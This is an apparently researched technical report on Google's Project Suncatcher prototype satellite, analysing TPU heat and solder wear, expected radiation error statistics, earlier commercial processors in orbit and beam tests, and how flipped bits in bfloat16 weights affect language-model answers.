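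Short runs limit what the mission can show about cooling and leave less time for radiation errors to appear. A 20-minute run mostly tests how much heat the structure can store. Google can still learn about the radiators from how fast the satellite cools afterward. In the example above, if the 20 kilograms of aluminum cooled by 20 degrees in 75 minutes, it would be losing about 80 watts more than it received.

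### What heat does to a working chip

Server chips avoid overheating by throttling, which means lowering the clock speed and often the voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, so cutting both speed and voltage by 10 percent reduces that power by about 27 percent. For a satellite short of power and radiator area, running the chips slightly slower all the time could be worthwhile. It could also make radiation errors more frequent, since lower voltage makes memory cells easier to flip.

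Transistors also leak current when they are switched off, and they leak more when hot. The leakage roughly doubles for every 10 to 25 degrees, depending on the design, and the extra current produces more heat, which increases the leakage again. The temperature settles if each degree of warming adds more to the heat the radiator sheds than to the heat the chip produces. A half-square-meter radiator at 330 kelvins sheds about 3.6 watts more for each degree it warms. If the chip leaks 30 watts and that doubles every 20 degrees, its heat rises by only about 1 watt per degree, so the temperature settles. A chip with much higher leakage or a much smaller radiator could keep getting hotter until it throttled or shut down.

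The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also sensitive to heat because the charge in its cells drains faster when they are hot. Standard server memory refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds up to 85°C, and twice as often above that. HBM has a temperature sensor so that the processor can adjust the refresh rate, but frequent refreshing leaves less time for reading and writing.

A bit lost to heat between refreshes looks the same as one flipped by a particle. To tell them apart, Google would need to record the memory's temperature with each error and check whether errors become more common toward the end of a run. A cell that leaks more after years of radiation will fail at a lower temperature than a new one. Latch-up, the short circuit that Google's proton test could not rule out, also starts more easily in a hot chip.

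### Wear from switching on and off

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming, while a circuit board expands by about 16. The materials of the chip's package fall in between, so the solder under the package absorbs part of the mismatch every time the temperature changes. If the package and the board differ by 5 parts per million per degree and both warm by 30 degrees, a solder ball 35 millimeters from the center shifts sideways by about 5 micrometers, or a little over 1 percent of its height if it is 0.4 millimeters tall. Each cycle can lengthen a crack that began during vibration testing or launch.

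Engineers estimate the number of cycles a joint survives with a form of the Coffin-Manson relation:

N ∝ 1 / ΔTⁿ

Here ΔT is the size of the temperature swing, and n is about 2 for common solders. Doubling the swing cuts the joint's life to about a quarter, so a few large swings can do more damage than many small ones.

Switching the TPUs on and off probably causes most of this wear, even in a mid-morning orbit with 15 passes through the Earth's shadow each day. The outer solar panels cool sharply in the dark, but the electronics sit inside a much heavier structure. If a 100-kilogram satellite lost 200 watts of incoming heat for 35 minutes, its interior would cool by only about 5 degrees. A TPU might warm by 30 degrees when it switches on. With n equal to 2, switching it on and off once does more than twice as much damage as a whole day of eclipses.

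A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes through eclipses in only about three months of the year, so its chips would go through few large temperature swings if they ran steadily. The prototype's on-and-off schedule therefore stresses the solder more per hour than the continuous service Google plans for its later satellites.

The temperature swings should not be severe enough to end the mission. One 30-degree swing a day for a year does about as much damage as 33 swings of 100 degrees, and sound solder joints commonly survive hundreds of 100-degree swings in laboratory tests. If Google ran a chip on every orbit, a year's damage would equal that of nearly 500 such swings, which could break some joints under a large package, particularly any that vibration had already cracked.

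## What has the satellite shown so far, and what can it measure?

At least one of the four TPUs works in orbit, along with its memory and its host. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published any error counts, radiation readings or chip temperatures from the flight. The satellite runs one chip at a time for only 15 to 20 minutes, so the mission will produce few radiation errors. If Google ran a chip once a day for a year, it would have about a 12 percent chance of seeing at least one silent error at the rate predicted from its ground tests.

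### From first contact to a haiku

Google was in contact with the satellite by 2 October, the day after launch. NPR reported that the plan was for Planet to get the satellite working before Google switched on the TPUs. The team spent about three weeks commissioning the satellite and checking its subsystems before starting machine-learning tests, according to 문 (2026), in *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬*. That caution makes sense because a running TPU puts a heavy load on the batteries and the cooling system.

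In the last week of October, Google sent a prompt to a copy of Gemma 4, one of its open-weight models, stored on the satellite. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the reply the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the simple program many people write first in a new programming language. He described it as the first AI response from a "data center class TPU" in orbit. The claim is limited to this type of chip because Starcloud's Nvidia chip had already run a Gemma model in space.

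According to Stanciuc, Google sent the prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, and the reply arrived while the satellite was over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Svalbard is so far north that a satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within radio range on almost every circuit. The prompt asked for a haiku by a TPU orbiting the Earth, and Gemma wrote: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

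The team then asked for space-themed limericks and reports on the satellite's own systems. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally. According to Hüber's *Projekt Suncatcher*, the next phases of the mission will test how well the TPUs withstand heat and radiation. On 5 November, Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) reported that engineers were monitoring both, but it gave no results.

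Information Age also gives the satellite's altitude as 800 kilometers, which is probably wrong. Transporter flights typically go to 500 to 600 kilometers, and at 800 the satellite would be exposed to considerably more trapped protons. A dead satellite at 800 kilometers can stay up for a century or more, and US rules require operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of a mission, so Planet would need to reserve propellant to bring this one down.

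According to the same article, the satellite pauses every 15 minutes to cool. This weakens the idea that Google lengthened the runs to 20 minutes after seeing the first temperatures from orbit. The calculations below assume 20-minute runs. With 15-minute runs, all the expected counts would be a quarter lower.

### What one answer proves

The haiku shows that at least one chip, along with its memory, host and software, survived the launch and four weeks in a vacuum, and that the cooling system can support at least a short run.

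The haiku is much weaker evidence about radiation. A TPU can write a dozen words in about a second, and Google's beam test implies a rate of 8.8 silent errors per year of running, so the chance of an error in any given second is about one in 3.6 million. A chip with a thousand times that error rate would almost certainly have written the haiku too. A poem is also a poor way to detect a silent error, because there is no single correct version to compare it with.

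The haiku is also weak evidence of how long the chips will last. If Google's estimate of 150 rad(Si) a year is right, the chips had absorbed about 12 rad by 30 October, far below the 2,000 rad at which the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) showed its first irregularities in the ground test.

It is also unclear how many of the four TPUs have run. Beals wrote that "our chips have officially earned their space wings", and Hüber reports that the TPUs are in operation, but neither gives a number.

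A few short answers from a single small satellite cannot confirm that large-scale AI data centres are viable in space. Information Age makes the strongest claim to the contrary, writing that Google "has confirmed the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space".

### How many errors a year of running should produce

Radiation errors arrive at random, so a short mission can easily see more or fewer than the average. If a chip should have μ errors on average over some period, and the errors are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly n:

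P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

One 20-minute run a day adds up to 122 hours a year, or 1.4 percent of the year. At 8.8 silent errors per year of continuous running, the expected number on this schedule, μ, is 0.12 a year. The chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), so Google would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no silent errors in a year. Other faults would be rarer. The HBM should have 3.4 uncorrectable errors per year of continuous running, or 0.05 a year on this schedule.

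The satellite could run a chip at most once per orbit if it needs the rest of each 95-minute orbit to cool and recharge. That would give 1,845 hours of running and 1.85 expected silent errors, with a 16 percent chance of seeing none. The predicted error rate is uncertain, and across the plausible range of 5 to 20 errors a year, the expected count on this schedule would be from 1 to 4.

Carrying four chips doesn't raise these numbers, because each hour spent running one chip takes an hour away from another. If all four could run continuously, the satellite would have about 35 silent errors in a year, enough to measure the rate to within about 17 percent. The limits on power and cooling therefore prevent the mission from collecting 95 percent or more of its potential data on errors.

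A year of daily runs exposes a working chip to only about 2 rad, a dose that Google's proton beam delivered in one minute at its slowest setting. Google would need to observe about 25 errors to measure the silent error rate to within about 20 percent. The beam could produce that many in three and a half hours, while the satellite would need more than 13 years, even with a run on every orbit. The flight is still useful because it exposes the chips to the real mixture of particles, including heavy cosmic rays that the beam test left out, but it is much better suited to finding unexpected problems than to refining the estimated error rate.

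### What a year without errors would rule out

Suppose Google checks every calculation for a year and finds no errors. This doesn't mean that the error rate is zero, but it does make high rates unlikely. Setting e^(−μ) equal to 0.05 gives a μ of about 3. If the true rate were high enough to produce more than three errors on average, a clean year would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So at 95 percent confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is

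rate < 3 / T

where T is the running time in chip-years. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With one run a day, T is only 0.0139 years, so the limit is 216 errors per chip-year. That is about 25 times the rate Google expects, so the team would learn very little from a year without errors. With a run on every orbit, the limit falls to 14, which would rule out the upper part of the plausible range but not the predicted rate of 8.8. To rule out that rate, a chip would have to run for a total of 124 days without an error, which at one run per orbit would take about 19 months, longer than the planned mission.

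A few silent errors could be strong evidence that the ground tests missed something, but an error-free record could do little to confirm their results. With one run a day, a single error would not be especially surprising, but two or more should happen less than 1 percent of the time if the prediction is right. With a run on every orbit, it would take about six errors to be as unlikely.

By the same rule, the flight can add little about latch-up, a short circuit that could destroy a chip. Even with a run on every orbit, a year without a latch-up would only show that the rate is no higher than 14 per chip-year. Guertin's rule for boards that pass a proton test already gives a limit of about one a year. Matching that limit would take close to 3 chip-years of running without a latch-up.

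### Timing the runs for the South Atlantic Anomaly

Google can collect more errors without running the chips for longer by timing runs to coincide with passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly, where about half of a near-polar satellite's memory errors typically occur. If silent errors follow the same pattern and the satellite makes six ten-minute passes a day, the error rate inside the anomaly is about 12 times the daily average. Google should then collect about six times as many errors in a 20-minute run that includes a full pass as in a 20-minute run at a random time.

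The table compares four schedules. Its last column gives the highest rate compatible with a year of no errors, averaged over the whole orbit.

| Schedule | Running time in a year | Expected silent errors | Chance of seeing none | Limit if none occur (per chip-year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run a day, at random times | 122 hours | 0.12 | 88% | 216 |
| One run a day, through the anomaly | 122 hours | 0.77 | 47% | 34 |
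| One run on every orbit, at random times | 1,845 hours | 1.85 | 16% | 14 |
| Six runs a day, all through the anomaly | 730 hours | 4.6 | 1% | 5.7 |

The last schedule is the best for measuring silent errors. It records more than twice as many as running on every orbit, in well under half the running time. A year without silent errors on this schedule would also be meaningful evidence that Google's prediction is too high.

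Running the chip during passes may strain the satellite more than the total running time suggests, because the passes come in groups on successive orbits. If the satellite flies in a mid-morning orbit, as its launch time suggests, about half of the passes happen late in the evening, local time, when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and the chip would have to run on the battery.

This schedule also has a scientific drawback, because runs in the anomaly mainly test the chip against protons, which Google has already done on the ground. The heavier cosmic rays arrive mostly at high latitudes, so Google should save some runs for the polar regions. Those runs would probably produce no errors, but a fault that never occurred in the proton beam on the ground would be most likely to appear there. A large solar burst would also be a good time to run a chip near the poles, though operators often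 prefer to switch sensitive equipment off during one.

All these counts are based on a dose of 150 rad a year. They may be somewhat high for this mission, because the prototype probably flies lower than the planned cluster and soon after a peak in solar activity.

### What the idle chips still record

Dose builds up in a chip whether or not it is running, so all four TPUs will receive about the same amount. The 150 rad expected in a year is 7.5 percent of the 2,000 rad at which the HBM began to show irregularities, so the flight cannot test that threshold unless the shielding is much thinner than Google's model assumes. If the HBM showed irregularities within the year, thin shielding would be one of the first explanations to check.

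Digital chips also usually degrade less from the same dose when they are off. With no voltage across the insulators to pull the electrons and holes apart, more of them recombine and less charge gets trapped. An unpowered chip cannot latch up either, because there is no current to sustain the latch-up. If three unpowered chips stayed healthy, that would therefore be weak evidence about how a chip in use ages.

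The idle chips could still be useful for comparison. All four TPUs went through the same launch and absorb similar radiation doses, but only the running chip undergoes the large temperature swings from switching on and off. If Google used one TPU for most of the runs and checked the others once a month, it could distinguish wear caused by use from damage that affects every chip. Sharing the work equally would test all four more thoroughly but lose this comparison. For a one-year mission, concentrating on one chip seems the better choice, as long as the others are checked monthly.

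Google might also learn more from the idle chips by keeping their memory on. HBM has a low-power mode, called self-refresh, that preserves its contents without help from the processor. If the TPU board allows this while the rest of the chip is off, Google could write a known pattern into the HBM of the three idle chips and read it back each day. At the rate from the beam test, three chips would have about 10 uncorrectable errors in a year, compared with 0.05 for one chip that runs once a day. The real number could be lower because some errors start in circuits that would be less active in self-refresh, which also still uses some energy.

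### The measurements that would help most

A dosimeter next to the TPUs would be the most useful instrument, because Google could then report errors per rad and compare them directly with the beam test. Without one, a low error count could mean either that the chips tolerate radiation well or that the satellite met less radiation than expected. One common kind of dosimeter is a transistor with a thick insulator, whose threshold voltage shifts as the insulator absorbs radiation. Google has not said whether the satellite carries a dosimeter.

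Corrected memory errors would give far better statistics than uncorrectable ones. The manufacturer's software hides most corrected errors in the HBM, as it did during the beam test. The host's main memory may be more useful, since servers commonly log each corrected error. Even at 12 flipped bits a day in 32 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of the rate on the Jason-2 satellite, a host that was always on would log over 4,000 errors in a year, enough to map where in the orbit they occur. Those counts would show whether Google's model of the radiation is roughly right, though they would not give the TPU's own error rate.

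Leaving the host on would also test the part of the computer most likely to crash. The beam test implies about 0.7 host crashes per year of running, so a host that ran all year would have about an even chance of crashing at least once.

To catch silent errors, the TPU should repeat a calculation whose exact answer Google knows. The host can compare a short checksum of each result with the correct one and send only the mismatches to the ground. A language model can also serve as the test if engineers fix its random choices so that the same prompt always gives the same output. The host should send the time, the satellite's position and the chip's temperature with each mismatch.

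A mismatch could have causes other than radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that silent data corruption can occur in any operating environment. For comparison, Google would need long runs of the same test on the flight chips before launch, or at least on similar chips on the ground. An error that recurs in the same circuit probably comes from a defect or damage, while errors from particles should be scattered across circuits and occur more often when the satellite is in the South Atlantic Anomaly.

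The satellite should also record the current on each of the board's power lines many times a second. A latch-up would appear as a sudden rise in current, and some latch-ups are too small to stop the chip immediately. A protection circuit that only switches the board off might save it but leave the engineers unsure what happened. Temperature readings from the chip, the HBM and the radiator would help distinguish errors caused by particles from those caused by heat, and show whether the cooling gets worse over the year.

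Finally, any error count should be reported with each chip's running time and how much of that time was spent in the anomaly. No errors in 2,000 hours is much stronger evidence of reliability than no errors in 100 hours, but a statement that the TPUs are working normally could describe either.

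## How have other unhardened processors fared in radiation tests and in orbit?

Unhardened processors have worked in space for months and sometimes years, but those with long records were either small or well protected. The clearest record of failures comes from two servers on the International Space Station, where nearly half of the storage drives failed while the processors kept running. The chip in orbit most similar to a TPU is an Nvidia H100 that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025. Starcloud does not appear to have published any error counts from it.

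### What Starcloud has reported about its H100

The satellite, Starcloud-1, weighs 60 kilograms and is about the size of a small refrigerator, according to Spaceflight Now's *Commercial space station demo, data center precursor launch on SpaceX Bandwagon-4 mission*. In December 2025 it ran one of Google's Gemma models and trained nanoGPT, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to Starcloud. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) presented the chip's successful operation as a demonstration that high-performance AI is feasible in orbit.

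Starcloud's training run may have been very short. The company trained nanoGPT on the works of Shakespeare, and according to Karpathy's instructions, a small Shakespeare model takes about three minutes to train on an A100, the H100's slower predecessor. Processing radar data for Capella Space, another satellite company, is probably a longer test of the chip. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* describes that work as Starcloud's first commercial use of the satellite but doesn't give its running time.

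Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings* that the H100 had not yet had a problem that required a restart. He said that power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention than the chip. He added that the satellite carries five Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI developers use), of which the H100 is the best known.

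The Next Web reports that one of Starcloud's GPUs, an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, failed during launch, but it doesn't give a cause. If that card was one of the five, the launch failure rate was 20 percent, but with so few cards the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent. The failure is still a warning for Google, which has confirmed only that at least one of its four TPUs works.

Independent evidence covers only the satellite as a whole. Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, a satellite-tracking page, lists radio data received as late as 7 November 2026, so the satellite's radio and power supply were still working after a year. Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1* estimates that the satellite will stay in orbit for another one to three years. Radio contact does not show whether the H100 still works, and everything published about the chip's health seems to come from the company.

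### What a record without restarts can prove

Johnston spoke a few months after the December demonstrations, when the satellite had probably been in orbit for about half a year. If the H100 had run that whole time without a restart, its true rate could still be as high as six restarts a year, by the rule of three. If it had run for only a tenth of that time, the upper limit would be 60 restarts a year.

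Google's beam test predicts about 0.03 crashes a year for a TPU. A chip a hundred times more likely to crash would probably also have run occasionally for half a year without a restart. Johnston's statement is therefore good evidence against crashes every few days, but we can't use it to tell a fairly reliable chip from a very reliable one.

A restart count also leaves out silent errors. Johnston argued that most flipped bits don't affect the quality of a GPU's output. Even if he is right, Starcloud would need to compare results with known answers to measure how often silent errors happen, and he did not describe such a check.

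Starcloud-1's orbit is a harder test than Google's for trapped protons but an easier one for heavy cosmic rays. The satellite flies at about 500 kilometers in an orbit tilted only 45.4 degrees to the equator. It spends about 28 percent of its time between 10 and 40 degrees south, where most of the South Atlantic Anomaly lies, compared with about 17 percent for a near-polar satellite. At the same altitude and behind the same shielding, its chips should meet about 1.7 times as many trapped protons as those on a near-polar satellite. But it never flies over the polar regions, where chips are more exposed to heavy cosmic rays.

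Like Google, Starcloud cannot run its chip continuously. The company submerged the GPU, the motherboard and the power systems in a material that melts as it absorbs heat. If the material is similar to paraffin wax, which takes about 200 kilojoules per kilogram to melt, an H100 running at 700 watts for 20 minutes would melt about 4 kilograms of it. The satellite must then radiate that heat away before the next long run.

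This material may also have protected the chip. It would cushion the boards during launch, and 1 centimeter of wax slows protons about as much as 4 or 5 millimeters of aluminum. A layer just over 2 centimeters thick would roughly match the 10 millimeters of aluminum in Google's dose estimate, but Starcloud has not said how thick its layer is.

Johnston said Starcloud had tested hardware twice with protons and once with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The heavy-ion results would be especially useful because Google has tested Trillium only with protons, but Johnston called the findings core intellectual property and gave no numbers. Starcloud's next satellite could provide better flight data because it has a large deployable radiator. The Next Web gave its launch date as October 2026, but by August the launch had slipped to 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises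 $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

### Servers on the space station

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American server maker, has the longest record with ordinary servers in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites its two Spaceborne Computers as evidence that spacecraft can host general-purpose computing. The first was a pair of commercial servers that launched to the International Space Station in August 2017 and returned in June 2019. To protect them, HPE relied on software that slowed or idled the servers when sensors reported dangerous conditions. The company kept an identical pair on the ground for comparison.

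The servers were still usable at the end, but HPE reported that nine of their 20 solid-state drives had failed. Over about 22 months, that equals a loss of roughly 28 percent of the surviving drives each year. Data centers on Earth typically lose about 1 percent a year. Chance could explain some of this gap, but not all of it.

Accumulated dose is an unlikely explanation. Instruments inside the station typically measure about 0.025 rad a day, so the drives would have absorbed less than 20 rad, far too little to wear out flash memory. More likely, single particles upset the small processors that control the drives, or the drives shared a weakness unrelated to radiation. Either way, the result fits Johnston's remark about solid-state drives. Google's satellite also has to store its software and AI model, and a TPU is useless if the host cannot load them.

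HPE's second Spaceborne Computer reached the station in February 2021. Its GPU was reportedly an Nvidia T4, a data center model. If so, Starcloud's H100 was not the first data center GPU in space, though it was far more powerful than any earlier GPU there.

Conditions on the station are much easier than on a small satellite. The servers sat inside a pressurized module, surrounded by thick walls and other equipment, with air to carry away their heat. Astronauts could replace parts. The station's orbit, like Starcloud-1's, also avoids the highest latitudes. If a server part fails often on the station, Google has good reason to worry about it, but a part that survives there could still fail on Google's satellite.

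### Small processors on Mars and in Earth orbit

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA landed on Mars in February 2021, used a Qualcomm Snapdragon 801, a smartphone processor. NASA planned five flights in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 over nearly three years. It stopped flying in January 2024 after damaging its rotor blades.

The Snapdragon, a phone chip, handled navigation and images, while two microcontrollers designed for safety-critical uses such as cars kept the helicopter stable. Another chip monitored both microcontrollers and could switch to the spare or restart a faulty one. An upset in the Snapdragon therefore would not necessarily bring down the helicopter immediately.

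The radiation was also mild. Mars has no radiation belts, and its atmosphere, though thin, puts about as much matter above Ingenuity's landing site as 7 centimeters of aluminum would. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.02 rad a day elsewhere on the surface. At that rate, Ingenuity would have absorbed a little over 20 rad in three years, about what Google expects a TPU to absorb in seven or eight weeks. Ingenuity is good evidence that a commercial processor can keep working for years with the right supervision, but it is almost no evidence of how one would withstand the dose a TPU will face.

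Ordinary AI chips have also flown on satellites that observe the Earth. Li and colleagues describe Φsat-1, a European satellite that used AI on a low-power Intel vision chip to discard cloudy images instead of transmitting them. Planet, Google's partner on Suncatcher, launched a Jetson, a compact Nvidia AI computer, on its Pelican-2 satellite in January 2025. The Next Web credits another company, Aethero, with launching the first Jetson into space, also in 2025. These missions show that small AI processors can do useful work in orbit, but their operators do not seem to have published error counts with running times.

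Heat and power can limit small computers too. Li and colleagues found that both restricted how much computing the commercial processors could do on BUPT-1, a satellite from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. A chip that an operator says "worked for a year" may therefore have spent anywhere from a few hours to thousands of hours computing.

Google's own chips have been in orbit since March 2023, when NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center sent a card it had built to the outside of the space station. The card holds three Edge TPUs, the small chips that Google sells under the Coral name. Engineers can give each chip a separate job, or have all three do the same job and take the majority answer. These chips are another reason Google's claim of a first in October 2026 covers only a "data center class TPU".

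An Edge TPU uses about 2 watts and performs 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while Trillium is about 450 times as fast. The Edge TPU has only about 8 megabytes of on-chip memory and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Particles have far fewer places to cause an error in it, so even a perfect record over several years would be little evidence of how Trillium would perform.

The table compares these flights with Google's.

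| Processor | Location | Protection | Time in space | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 on Starcloud-1 | 500 km orbit, tilted 45° | Heat-absorbing material of unknown thickness | Since November 2025, not running continuously | No restarts in the first months, according to the company |
| HPE servers | Inside the space station, about 400 km | Pressurized module, equipment and crew | 22 months | Nine of 20 drives failed |
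| Snapdragon 801 on Ingenuity | Surface of Mars | Atmosphere and supervising chips | Nearly 3 years on Mars | 72 flights; damaged blades ended the flying |
| Three Edge TPUs | Outside the space station | Card housing, with optional majority voting | Since March 2023 | Design and uses, but apparently no long-term error counts |
| Four Google TPUs | Near-polar orbit, probably 500 to 600 km | Not published for the prototype | Since October 2026, in runs of 15 to 20 minutes | At least one chip answered prompts |

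### Beam tests of other AI chips

Beam tests give better data than these flights because experimenters know how many particles hit the chip and can check every answer. In 2022, Paolo Rech and colleagues published a neutron test of the Edge TPU that was probably the largest exposure of a Google chip. They put the chip in beams of fast and slow neutrons while it ran basic calculations and eight versions of image-recognition networks. The fast beams delivered a total of about 3.4 trillion neutrons per square centimeter, equal to some 30 million years of natural exposure at sea level.

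Fast neutrons are a good stand-in for the protons in orbit. Google's expected dose of 150 rad(Si) a year corresponds to about 1.2 billion protons per square centimeter. Assuming a neutron and a proton are equally likely to cause an error, the Edge TPU received the equivalent of nearly 2,900 years of that exposure in tests by Rech's team. The team saw many errors, but most changed the result only slightly. Neutrons don't ionize silicon directly, so the test could not replace a dose test or reproduce a direct hit by a heavy cosmic ray.

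NASA (2024) tested the SAKURA-I, an AI accelerator from EdgeCortix, with 200 MeV protons. The chip ran YOLOv5, a program that finds and labels objects in images. The chip suffered no destructive faults, but some of YOLOv5's confidence scores changed. NASA called these errors tolerable when the chip still identified the objects correctly.

That definition makes the result hard to compare with Google's. A test that requires every number to match would count a changed confidence score as silent data corruption, even if the label stayed the same. The beam was also extremely intense, at up to about a billion protons per square centimeter per second. At that intensity, a chip as sensitive as Trillium would make about seven silent errors a second, so several could affect a single image. Such a beam is reasonable for finding destructive faults, but a less intense one is better for counting individual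 errors.

NASA also tested the first SAKURA with heavy ions in April and June 2024. It later tested the next model, the SAKURA-II, partly to develop a standard method for testing accelerators that have no operating system of their own. Such a chip depends on a host computer, so testers have to distinguish its failures from the host's.

GPUs have a longer testing history. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes a NASA test of a consumer graphics card with 200 MeV protons. The test was meant as a baseline because nobody had tested that model before. The GTX 1050 has 3.3 billion transistors, about a twenty-fourth as many as the H100. At Sandia National Laboratories, Cannon, Lee and colleagues tested two compact processors, Nvidia's Xavier NX and AMD's V1605B, with protons and heavy ions (*Proton and Heavy Ion SEE Data on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs*). They looked for latch-up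 and flipped bits, and tested the chips both idle and running.

Low-power chips like these are easier than a TPU to test with heavy ions, but beam time is scarce for them too. One electronics group at CERN has recently used only about 40 hours of heavy-ion beam a year, partly because of travel, scheduling and cost, according to *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation*.

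Latch-up is the best reason to repeat such tests on a TPU. *Heavy Ion Radiation Assessment of a 100G/200G Commercial Optical Coherent DSP ASIC*, a paper on a 16-nanometer network chip, cites other researchers' findings that chips with FinFET transistors are more prone to latch-up than older, flat designs. Trillium's low core voltage should still protect most of the chip, but engineers can't assume that a newer chip is safer in every respect.

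### How often smaller computers fail in a beam

One recent proton test gives enough detail for a rough comparison with Google's host. Memon and colleagues ran a small image-recognition network on an accelerator they installed on a Zynq UltraScale+, a commercial chip with its own processor. They counted nine faults while delivering 42.9 billion protons per square centimeter at energies between 20 and 58 MeV, which works out to a cross-section of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimeters.

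In Google's expected environment, that would mean about one fault every four years, though with only nine faults recorded, the true rate could be about half or twice as high. Google's beam test implies that a TPU's host would crash about once every 17 months, or about three times as often. The comparison is loose, because the nine faults include silent wrong answers as well as crashes, and the protons had lower energies than Google's. But it suggests that Google's host is not unusually fragile.

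Software also affects how often a computer crashes. Drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, can access the memory of the system's core, called the kernel, even when idle. The *Compendium of NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's Recent Radiation Effects Test Results* (2024) reports that a system was significantly less reliable in the beam when drivers were loaded into its kernel, but that the number of drivers made little difference. The TPUs need at least one driver, so removing the others would probably not make Google's host much more reliable.

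### Which comparisons with Suncatcher are fair

Starcloud-1 is the best comparison for launch, cooling and proton exposure because it is a small satellite with a large commercial chip. The comparison would be more useful if Starcloud published the chip's running hours, silent errors and shielding. HPE's servers are more relevant to Google's host computer, especially its storage, than to the TPUs. Google's own beam test is the best published evidence for the rate of silent errors in a large accelerator, since the Edge TPU and SAKURA are much smaller chips with different memory.

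Chip size matters a great deal when comparing records. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimeters, while an Edge TPU's whole package covers 25. If errors were proportional to area, running one H100 for a year would provide as much evidence as running more than 30 Edge TPUs for a year. The real ratio also depends on the manufacturing process and on how much of each chip stores data.

Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform redesigned for space with SpaceX. If such a system works well in orbit, that will be weaker evidence that an ordinary server board would work there than a successful H100 would be, because the redesign may have removed the ordinary board's weak points.

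The published record is probably too favorable. Companies have good reason to announce that a chip works in orbit, but little reason to announce that it later failed. Starcloud, for example, does not mention the failed A6000 on its mission page. Even an operator willing to report failures may not know which part failed, because a satellite that stops transmitting rarely leaves evidence. If 20 percent of missions with ordinary processors failed, and operators published every success but only half the failures, the published failure rate would be 11 percent.

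## What do radiation errors do to an AI model, and how can they be caught?

Most flipped bits have little or no effect on a language model's answer, but a few can multiply a number by 10³⁸ and ruin the calculation. Errors do more harm in training than in use, because a bad result can spread to every chip in the job and stay in the model. At the rate implied by Google's beam test, a cluster of 10,000 chips in orbit would make about 10 silent errors an hour. In ground tests, software checks caught most of the harmful errors while using a few percent of the computing time, but those tests did not involve radiation.

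### One flipped bit in one weight

TPUs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent that sets the number's scale, and seven hold a fraction that sets its digits:

value = ± (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.0234375, which is 1.5 × 2⁻⁶. It is stored with a fraction of 64 and an exponent of 121, or 01111001 in binary. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes the weight, for six of the 16 bits.

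| Flipped bit | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.02356 | 0.5 percent larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0156 | One-third smaller |
| Sign bit | −0.0234 | Opposite sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0117 | Halved |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | Practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 8 × 10³⁶ | Enormous |

According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount. The bits are numbered from 0 to 7, so the factor for the highest bit is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous.

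The small error has little effect because each layer of the model adds up thousands of products. If 4,096 products have similar sizes and random signs, their sum is typically about 64 times as large as any one of them, so an error of 0.5 percent in one product changes the sum by less than 0.01 percent. Storing the sum in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 percent, so rounding usually removes the error.

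When a radiation error makes a weight enormous, its product is far larger than all the others in the sum. Most models then normalize the layer's output by dividing all its numbers by their typical size. One huge number raises that typical size so much that the division shrinks the others to almost nothing, and the model loses the information they carried. The calculation may also overflow to infinity and then produce NaN ("not a number"), which is easy to detect.

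### How often the answer changes

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used software to flip one bit per run in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. They tested the models on 13 sets of questions, with ten runs per question. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on math and programming.

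The position of the flipped bit mattered most. In Microsoft's Phi model, flips in the highest exponent bit cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84 percent to 63 percent, while flips at any other position left it above 80 percent.

The harm also depended on when an error occurred. In a multiple-choice test, the first word the model writes is usually the answer, so later errors did almost no harm. In longer answers, the models recovered less often from early errors than from late ones. A flip in a stored weight could do more damage than one in a single calculation, because the model reuses the weight for every word. On one programming test, average accuracy fell from 42 percent to 40 percent with errors in single calculations, and to 38 percent with errors in stored weights.

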